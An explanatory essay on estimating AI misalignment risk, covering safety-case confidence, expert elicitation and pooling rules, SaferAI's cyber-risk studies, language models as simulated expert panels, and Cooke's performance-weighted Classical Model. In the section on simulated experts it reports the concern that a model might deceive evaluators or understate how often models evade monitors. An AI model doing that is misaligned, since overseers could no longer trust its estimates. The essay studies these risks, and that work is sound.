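In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

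Physicists have given much smaller estimates than that in the debate over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, which *Probing the Improbable* uses as its test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano as speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though nobody could be that sure of having made no mistake.

There is some evidence that flaws are common. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is presumably higher. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. These comparisons are imperfect, but an argument about AI misalignment has much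 less established science to rely on than a drug calculation, so 1 in 1,000 would be a very optimistic estimate of the chance that it contains a serious flaw.

They suggest estimating how likely an argument is to be sound by asking separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model of the situation is adequate given the theory, and whether its calculations are correct. In Anthropic's argument, the theory might be that dangerous models leave visible signs, the model would be the three kinds of misalignment and eight pathways, and the calculations would include the figures for monitoring. If an evaluator gave these probabilities of 95%, 90% and 98%, multiplying them would give an 84% chance that the argument is sound and a 16% chance that it is flawed. If the risk were 1% when the argument is flawed, the total risk would be at least 0.16%, even if the argument seemed to show that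 the risk was zero.

Uncertainty could also mean that the risk is lower than calculated, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. The correction matters much less for moderate estimates, since adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but barely changes a risk of 10%.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A mistake in the calculations for a bridge doesn't mean that the bridge will fall, because most bridges stand and engineers build in a margin. The evaluator should use whatever probability they would have given without the argument. Bridges have plenty of records to base this on, but loss of control has none, and experts' opinions of it range from implausible to likely. With a 16% chance of a flaw, an evaluator who would otherwise have said 0.01% gets a minimum risk estimate of 0.0016%, and one who would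 have said 10% gets a minimum of 1.6%. The method doesn't settle their disagreement, but it shows that a company's argument can't bring the second evaluator below 1.6% unless the argument becomes more reliable.

Every argument could be flawed, which some may think makes reassurance impossible, but Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two independent arguments each have a 16% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is about 2.6%. But if both assume that models lack covert capabilities, and there is a 5% chance that this is false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 5%.

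If tiny probabilities of enormous harm deserve attention, anyone could block any activity by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that people who warn about AI aren't claiming tiny probabilities. This is a fair answer for the general debate, but an evaluator whose estimate really is tiny still needs to give a reason for it, such as a known weakness in a safeguard, and not just point out that mistakes are possible.

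### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues tried to quantify how confident a reader should be in one. They examined part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through hacking. That part had seven components, and to reach 95% confidence in it, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each.

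The researchers calculated the overall confidence in two ways. Multiplying the seven confidences of 99.3% gives 0.993⁷, or about 95%. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives 4.9%, which also leaves about 95%. They suspect that such high confidence in a component would be very hard to achieve when it depends on judgements about the future. A complete safety case would be harder still, since one with 50 independent components would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach the same 95%.

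Multiplying the confidences requires the components to be independent, but adding the doubts gives an upper limit on the total doubt whether they are or not. If all seven components always failed together, the total doubt would be only 0.7%. A safety case of this kind fails if any one component fails, so a shared cause reduces the total doubt by leaving fewer separate ways to fail. A shared cause had the opposite effect on the three factors of 0.1, increasing the risk, because all three had to be high for the risk to be high.

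A 5% doubt about a safety case is also different from a 5% chance of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to trusting a forecaster who says it will be sunny and is right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecast is. They add that it is hard to be confident in a developer's claim that a system poses no risk at all, but that a weaker claim, such as a maximum probability of a given amount of damage, may deserve more confidence. For catastrophes the weaker claim seems more useful, because readers can see how much risk remains even if the argument is right.

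The required confidence can be extremely high. Suppose an evaluator thinks the risk would be 3% if the safety case were wrong, and wants this possibility to add no more than 0.01% to the total. The doubt about the safety case then has to be below 0.33%. By the adding method, that means about 99.95% confidence in each of seven components. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reach the levels that catastrophic harms would require. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, and recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws.

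They think the attempt improves a safety case even when the final number isn't credible, because developers have to say what they doubt. But it may not reveal a missing scenario. Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't aim to search comprehensively for ways things could go wrong, and argue that developers should build a risk model first and use its results in the safety case.

Someone also has to estimate the probability of each component. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method in which language models play all the experts. Its main advantage is that others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is harder with a panel of people. But the models may share blind spots, so repeating the procedure could give the same wrong answer each time. This is a particular concern when the question is whether language models can deceive their evaluators.

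## Asking experts for probabilities and pooling the answers

After splitting a risk into parts, an evaluator needs a probability for each part. Many of these probabilities can't be looked up. For example, nobody has counted how often misaligned models evade monitors. Evaluators therefore have to rely on expert elicitation.

An elicitation begins with a question, which has to be as precise as a verdict. The analysts recruit experts, send them all the same evidence and usually set some practice questions, because an expert in computer security may never have estimated a probability. Each expert answers alone and writes down their reasons. The experts then see one another's answers, challenge them and answer again. The analysts combine the final answers using a rule they chose in advance, and keep a record of every estimate.

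*Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* distinguishes the decision-makers who need the answer, the analysts who design the questions, the facilitators who run the discussion, and the experts. One person can fill several roles if everyone is clear about which role is which. A company's head of monitoring might know better than anyone how the monitoring fails, but shouldn't also write the questions about those failures.

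Research in many fields has found that years of experience, self-ratings and colleagues' recommendations don't predict who will judge well, according to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). This is a reason to recruit a varied group, not just the most eminent people.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

In a Delphi study, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, the experts usually do not meet. A facilitator collects their estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary and asks them to revise, often until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior person to sway the rest. But the process is slow, and answers can converge because people move towards the average without learning anything.

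The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method. The experts investigate the question and give a private estimate, then discuss everyone's estimates with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and let the experts share evidence, and they don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analysts combine these with a formula.

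The Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, asks experts to agree on a single probability distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible value is. Each expert first writes down their own judgements, which a facilitator turns into a curve, and the group discusses the curves before agreeing on one for the group. The group's curve should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion, so experts can accept it without giving up their own views.

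To reach agreement this way, a group has to examine why its members disagree, which pooling their answers with a formula doesn't require. For loss of control, though, IDEA seems the better choice, because experts disagree so widely about the risk that a single agreed curve could reflect negotiation more than evidence.

Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA procedure on 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperatures. They assigned 76 people at random to eight groups and later compared their answers with what happened. The pooled group estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both. This is good evidence that the procedure works for quantities people routinely measure, but it doesn't show that a group can judge a rare event nobody has seen.

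### The four-step question

If an analyst asks for a best guess and then a range around it, people tend to stay too close to the guess. IDEA therefore asks four things in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts have to consider how the answer could be very low or very high before they give a number. They also choose their own confidence level, because when people are asked for 90% ranges, those ranges usually contain the truth much less than 90% of the time.

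The analyst then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert thinks a monitor misses between 2% and 10% of sabotage attempts, with a best guess of 4% and 60% confidence in the range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 1% to 13%. This adjustment is rough and can produce impossible values, such as a negative miss rate, which the analyst has to cut off at zero.

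One could measure a miss rate over many attempts, but it is less clear what a range means for the probability of a single catastrophe, which will either happen or not. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) notes that many researchers defend such ranges mainly because giving them makes people think harder about their best guess, and that this benefit needs more evidence.

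### How the pooling rule can decide the verdict

Suppose three experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Three common rules for pooling their answers give very different results:

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 1% + 20%) / 3 | 7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of (1/999 × 1/99 × 1/4), or odds of about 1 to 73 | 1.3% |
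| Median | the middle estimate | 1% |

A company that had promised to stop at 5% would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the other two, even though the experts' answers were the same.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts understands the problem correctly and the evaluator has no idea which. Each expert then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the total probability is the average of their estimates. The same reasoning applies when an evaluator averages over the chance that an argument is sound and the chance that it is flawed. However, the highest estimate dominates the mean. The 20% estimate alone contributes 6.7 percentage points, so the result is unreliable if that expert was careless.

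The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean. Suppose everyone learns of a failed test with a likelihood ratio of 10. The geometric mean gives a pooled probability of 12% whether the analyst updates each expert's estimate before pooling or pools first and then updates. The arithmetic mean gives 27% if the analyst updates first and 43% if the analyst pools first. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the most optimistic expert said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, a difference few people can judge, the pooled figure would fall from 1.3% to 0.14%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move.

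The median protects against a single expert who misread the question or wants to influence the result, because it doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from it. It would still be 1% if the most worried expert said 90%.

None of these averages is right if the experts have different evidence. Suppose two experts both start with a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and each then sees it pass a different, independent test that an aligned model is five times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. Each now says 2.2%, so any average is 2.2%. Someone who knew about both tests would update by a factor of 25 and get 0.4%. This is one reason to have experts share their evidence before the final round.

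Analysts can also give experts unequal weight, for example by their tested accuracy. Hanea and colleagues tried many substitutes for accuracy tests, such as the quality of an expert's written reasoning or willingness to change their mind, on three sets of questions with known answers. Most of these weighting rules performed about equally well, and most beat the simple average and the median. One set asked whether social science findings would replicate, where a probability near 0.1% is rarely a sensible answer, so results from that set are little help in choosing a rule for catastrophes.

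When experts have seen the same evidence but disagree about what it means, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities seems the safest default, provided someone examines the reasons behind the highest estimate. The evaluator should choose the pooling rule before seeing the answers and publish the individual estimates so that readers can try other rules.

### Averaging ranges

When experts give ranges, the analyst must also choose how to combine them. One option is to average their quantiles, the points below which a given share of the probability lies. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a monitor misses between 8% and 12% of sabotage attempts, and another is 90% sure that it misses between 28% and 32%. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of 18% to 22%, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true rate.

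Averaging the distributions gives each expert's curve half the weight. If the curves are bell-shaped, the pooled curve has humps near 10% and 30%, and its 90% range is about 8% to 32%. The average is 20% under both methods, but the chance that the monitor misses more than a quarter of attempts is practically zero under the first and 50% under the second.

Averaging quantiles makes sense if the experts are making small, unrelated errors around the same answer, because the errors partly cancel out. If the experts have incompatible theories of how the monitor works, averaging hides their disagreement. For a risk verdict, that is usually more dangerous than failing to average out small errors.

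When a risk is the product of several factors, the analyst should multiply each expert's own factors together first and then average the products, just as they should when the factors share a premise. This keeps each expert's view of the problem intact.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

The nonprofit SaferAI has made some of the most detailed attempts to use elicitation for AI risk. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware. They used five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task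 its model could solve. Professional forecasters estimated that the group's chance without a model was 25%.

The workshop followed IDEA but lasted only two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. The seven experts who completed it estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

Discussion helped on the easiest task. One expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. The mean of the seven estimates fell from 35% to 28%, while the median stayed at 28%. The researchers later removed two experts' answers from the analysis because those experts had misinterpreted the question.

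But the experts had worked in two separate groups, and each converged on its own theory. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard puzzles. The other thought that puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware. Running the model on more puzzles wouldn't have settled the disagreement. Because of the split, the estimates also contained less information than seven independent opinions, and possibly not much more than two.

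SaferAI then built a larger method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It splits each kind of attack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Experts use the four-step question to estimate these factors for models of increasing ability. A computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers and multiplies the values. This averages the experts' distributions without mixing one expert's factors with another's.

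The researchers also tested whether a reviewer was paying attention. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but evaluators could easily copy it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part. The panel covered only one of these kinds of attack, ransomware against small businesses, because that alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round.

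The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. In the simulations, a few very bad outcomes pulled the average total risk above the middle half of the results, so reporting the median would have been much more reassuring than reporting the mean. Some answers were also odd. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently ignoring that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

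Experts whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually be less certain, and so give wider ranges. Some did this consistently, with a correlation of up to 0.8 between their distance from the average and the width of their ranges, but for others the correlation was as low as 0.08. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, which seems right.

They also intend the method to cover loss of control. That would be harder, because the cyberattack experts started from records of what criminals already do without AI, and loss of control has no such records. Experts would have to estimate a baseline as well as the change from it.

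### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A much larger panel has estimated the risk from misalignment directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the later rounds, the experts saw how everyone had answered and why, and could revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

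For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts' average probability of a catastrophe from misalignment was about 17% if organisations and governments took no new measures, and 9% with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. For dangerous capabilities, a category that overlaps with misalignment, the figures were 21.5% and 12%.

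These are arithmetic means, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, with misalignment among the more disputed risks. An average of 17% could come from a panel that mostly said about 17%, or from one in which a quarter said 60% and the rest said just under 3%. The study's 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how the individual answers were spread or give a range for the true risk.

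The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, because some members volunteered and everyone rated their own specialty. Nobody had tested how well they forecast. $100 billion in losses is a far lower threshold than the destabilisation of global systems, so these figures and Anthropic's "low" could both be right. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe have produced far lower probabilities.

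### Language models as experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and a risk model with hundreds of factors would need far more time than experts are likely to give. Researchers have therefore tried using language models as the panel. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and compared its answers on ransomware with those of their human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

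Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea on questions with known answers. They showed panels of language models various AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks, held back one score at a time and asked the panels to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average and had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the true scores. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation dropped to 0.30 on one benchmark and became negative on the other two.

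These panels can estimate an ordinary success rate when they know something about the systems involved. They were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried human group by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. The models generally stayed close to the humans near known baselines but diverged when they had to extrapolate, and estimating loss-of-control risk requires a great deal of extrapolation.

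In the ransomware study, both panels underestimated ransom payments, and their written reasoning showed why. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the payment is $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had started by multiplying the two figures, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. When the researchers made this explicit, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Trying out questions in this way may be the best current use of simulated panels, because it costs little and doesn't depend on the models being right.

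Giving one model several personas adds very little variety to its estimates. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points. After the personas had seen a summary of one another's views, the difference fell to 0.5. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4. Agreement among five simulated experts on one model therefore mostly reflects that single model's opinion.

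*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to set out the arguments about using simulated experts. The main argument for simulating experts is that human experts are scarce and expensive, especially those who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Skilled general forecasters might replace some of these experts, but participants doubted that this would work for highly technical questions. Participants also found it promising that simulated estimates can correlate strongly with human estimates or with known results.

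Jackson and colleagues point out, however, that agreement with human experts doesn't make a model's estimate accurate when the experts themselves disagree. A model's answers also reflect its training data, which may be biased or manipulated. Policymakers may not accept a model's probability even if it is as good as a human's. Jackson and colleagues' most serious concern is that the method is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. More capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other aim.

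They recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight and much more validation, rather than excluding them. How far evaluators trust simulated experts should depend on the question. Evaluators can use ordinary checks on a model's estimate of how long a typical company takes to notice a break-in, and the model has no obvious reason to distort it. Its estimate of how often models like itself could evade a monitor is much harder to check, and a misaligned model would have a reason to understate it.

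## Weighting experts by tested accuracy

The usual averages give every expert on a panel equal weight, even though experts differ greatly in how well they state probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields. Its supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, shows that only 140 of the 530 gave probabilities good enough to pass a standard statistical test at the 5% level. Within a panel, the best expert's score on that test was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

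Cooke's Classical Model gives more influence to the experts who do well on this test. The model is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the data fit it. Officials relied on it during the eruption on Montserrat, and engineers have used it for dams and reactors.

### Seed questions

The test consists of seed questions, usually about ten. One panel for the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Experts aren't expected to know such a figure, so they give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for it. An expert's 5% quantile, for example, is the value that they think the true figure has a 5% chance of falling below.

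Seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the questions the panel must answer. In a Dutch study of flood defences, the experts had to judge how far predicted water levels would differ from measured ones when the water was more than 3.5 metres above its baseline. Their seed questions were about the same error at around 2 metres, where measurements existed. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, also describe an unsuccessful test, in which a panel on space debris had to say how many tracked particles entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated, so the test measured nothing useful.

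General-knowledge questions don't work as seed questions, the questions used to test the experts, because scores on them don't predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, also warn against turning the test into a memory exercise. They think the best seed questions ask about results in the experts' own subject that will be published shortly after the elicitation. They recommend at least 15 questions if the workshop lasts a day or more.

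### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares the analyst actually observes over N seed questions s₁ to s₄. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two sets are:

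D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when they match exactly, and an interval that contains no true answers adds nothing to the sum. The calibration score is then

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × D)

where χ² is a random quantity with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. A score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for the expert's errors.

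Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions. For Expert A, one true answer falls below the 5% quantile, four fall in each of the middle intervals and one falls above the 95% quantile. The calculation is

2N × D = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89

and the chance of a chi-square value at least that large is 0.83. The other two experts are more overconfident:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | 2N × D | Calibration score |
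|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

A's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because the number of answers that fall in an interval must be a whole number. C's ranges should have contained the true answer nine times out of ten, but they contained it only twice.

### The information score

Since well calibrated answers can still be uninformative, the analyst also measures how concentrated each expert's probabilities are. For each question, the analyst takes the full span of values that the panel gave, including the true answer if it is known, and usually adds 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. If rᵢ is the fraction of the full span that an interval occupies, the information score for that question is

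I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole span scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles at 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles at 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score here. The analyst averages the scores over all the seed questions. When the panel's answers differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, the analyst usually calculates the score on a logarithmic scale.

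The information score for an expert's range hardly depends on whether the range contains the truth. A confident fool can score very well.

### From scores to a pooled answer

Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off α:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Suppose A's information score is 0.55, B's is 1.15 and C's is 2.58, the score for quantiles of 48, 50 and 52. With no cut-off, the products are 0.46, 0.12 and 0.00001. A gets 80% of the weight, B gets 20%, and C gets about 0.002% despite having by far the highest information score. Calibration nearly always outweighs information like this. Among 322 experts in the older studies, the information scores that Hanea and Nane plot differ by a factor of only about 15, from 0.25 to 3.81, so a narrow range can't make up for a calibration score thousands of times lower than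 a colleague's.

The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions:

f(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x) / Σ wₑ

If A thinks there is a 30% chance that a monitor misses more than a tenth of sabotage attempts, B says 10% and C says 1%, the weighted pool gives 26%. Equal weights would give 14%.

To choose the cut-off α, the analyst scores each possible pool for calibration and information as if it were an expert, using the pool's own 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each seed question. The analyst raises α past each expert's calibration score in turn, which drops that expert from the pool, and keeps the value whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information scores. Here the analyst compares a pool of all three experts, a pool of A and B, and A alone. In a variant called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score for the question at hand instead of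 their average score, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question has less influence on that question.

The experts and whoever commissioned the study agree to the method before anyone sees the results. Cooke calls the outcome a "rational consensus". The experts don't have to believe the pooled answer, but anyone who rejects it has to say what was wrong with the method.

### Why honesty should pay

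Experts who know that their answers will determine how much influence they get have a reason to misreport their beliefs. Cooke designed the weights so that, over a long series of seed questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by giving the quantiles they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the proof. Suppose an expert states probabilities that differ from their real beliefs. If those beliefs are right, the observed shares will settle at something other than 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. D then stays above zero, so 2N × D grows with the number of questions and the calibration score falls towards zero. An honest expert's expected score doesn't fall like this. The information score can't make up the difference because it stays within fixed limits. The proof also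 needs the cut-off, which is why the formula has one.

This guarantee is weaker with only ten questions. An expert who makes every range far too wide, so that the truth never falls outside it, could have a tally of 0, 5, 5, 0. That gives a respectable calibration score of 0.55, but with a hundred questions in the same proportions the score would be 0.0001. In a short test, the information score therefore has to provide much of the deterrent against vague answers.

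Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether experts have an incentive to be honest about *each* variable. The calibration score depends only on the tally, so an expert who was sure of several answers could shift some of the ranges to produce a tally of 1, 4, 4, 1. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers average probabilities over the whole set. Cooke and Goossens reply that rules which score each variable separately are unsuitable for setting weights. An expert would need to know many of the answers to manipulate the tally, which is another reason to choose questions that nobody can look up.

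When Cooke and Goossens searched for the weights that gave the best-scoring pool, those weights often bore little relation to how well each expert had done. In a study of Dutch office rents, a pool of the first and third portfolio managers would have scored higher than the first alone. But the second manager was better calibrated than the third, so using that pool would have meant ignoring the better performer and listening to the worse one. Cooke's rule forbids this, even when it would raise the pool's score.

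### The first 45 panels

Cooke and Goossens compared the weighted pool with an equally weighted pool and the single best expert on 45 panels, scoring each by the product of its calibration and information. The weighted pool scored higher than both alternatives in 27 panels. In another 15 it was identical to the best expert, because one person had received all the weight. The best expert scored highest in two panels, and the equally weighted pool scored highest in one, which concerned the toxicity of ammonia.

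Equal weights did better on calibration alone. The equally weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.05 or less in only 7 of the 45 panels, compared with 12 for the best expert. It was usually a little less well calibrated than the weighted pool and much less informative. Hanea and Nane found a similar pattern in 63 studies with at least ten seed questions. The weighted pool was clearly better calibrated in 51% of the studies and equal weights in 8%, with no meaningful difference in the other 41%.

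In all these comparisons, the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. This gave those weights an advantage over equal weights, which are not fitted to any data. Clemen therefore also asked how the method performed on new questions. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised, and reported Clemen's view that the two kinds of pool would not differ significantly outside the seed questions.

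### Tests on fresh questions

The best test of weighting experts by accuracy would be to wait for the true answers to the real questions, but people mostly consult experts about things they can't observe in time. Researchers have instead used cross-validation, setting the experts' weights with some of the seed questions and testing the pooled judgement on the others. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) did this by leaving out one question at a time.

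This kind of test is somewhat biased against performance weights. When an analyst leaves out a question that an expert got badly wrong, the expert's score goes up, so the analyst gives that expert extra weight on the omitted question. Any split of a small set of questions has this problem to some degree.

Early cross-validations gave mixed results, and Cooke blames some of the disagreement on faulty calculations. In a 2008 article, Lin and Cheng gave performance weights a score of 0.06 on a panel about movable flood barriers, against 0.13 for equal weights. Cooke and Goossens had published 0.54 and 0.13 for what appears to be the same panel. Cooke also found errors in the code that Flandoli and colleagues had used. Performance weights didn't always score higher with correct code, however. On a panel about Vesuvius, they scored 0.23 in the recalculation, against 0.38 for equal weights.

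The recalculation used a program that Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani had published in 2014, checked against the standard software and applied to the older studies. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) then examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights had done better in 32 of these when tested on the same questions used to set them. For the cross-validation, Colson and Cooke chose to set the weights with 80% of the seed questions. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, and the program averages the results over all of them.

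Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, including the 33. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted pool had a higher combined score than the equally weighted pool in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 5 million times. The weighted pool's score was typically 1.63 times as high.

I think this establishes that performance weights do better on Cooke's own measure, even on new questions. It is less clear that evaluators should aim to score well on that measure. The average calibration score, taken separately, was lower for performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54, and they did better overall because their ranges were narrower.

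Cooke and colleagues call the loss modest, and point out that a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, compared with 0.43 here. But a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test, too few to penalise poor calibration much. I calculate that a perfectly calibrated pool would average about 0.56 on such tests, and that a pool whose 90% ranges contained the truth only 70% of the time would still average 0.40. An average of 0.43 is therefore what I would expect if the ranges contained the truth about three-quarters of the time. This estimate is rough, because the number of test questions varied between studies and cross-validation is slightly biased against the weights. Still, an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid false reassurance could reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated ranges.

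Cooke invented the method and also co-authored most of the validation studies. The data are public, so anyone can check the results, but more tests by people with no stake in the method would be welcome.

### Gains for central estimates

For users who want only a single best estimate, most of the benefit comes from combining the experts' whole distributions, and weighting the experts adds little. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of getting a central estimate for about 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians did worst. Its typical error was 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted pool of distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted pool. The equally weighted pool's error was therefore only about 1.13 times the performance-weighted pool's.

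The weighted pool came within 10% of the truth on 94 of 569 questions, compared with 81 for the equally weighted pool. The weights were based partly on these same questions, so the real advantage may be smaller. In the study of office rents, the equally weighted pool's medians were slightly closer to the truth, although its calibration was far worse.

Neither score rewards a median for being close to the truth, so this isn't really a failure of the method. But the case for performance weights does depend on how much the user cares about the rest of the distribution. For the salmonella question, a simple average of the experts' medians gave 533, whereas the medians of both kinds of pool were close to the true figure of 200, so an evaluator could get that improvement without performance weights.

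### Skill or luck

Performance weights make sense only if some experts really are better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the real experts' answers to imaginary experts, who each ended up with a mixture of several people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If the differences between experts were just noise, the real panels should look much like the scrambled ones.

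In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Chance alone would produce about two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that the differences might be pure noise in about a fifth of the studies.

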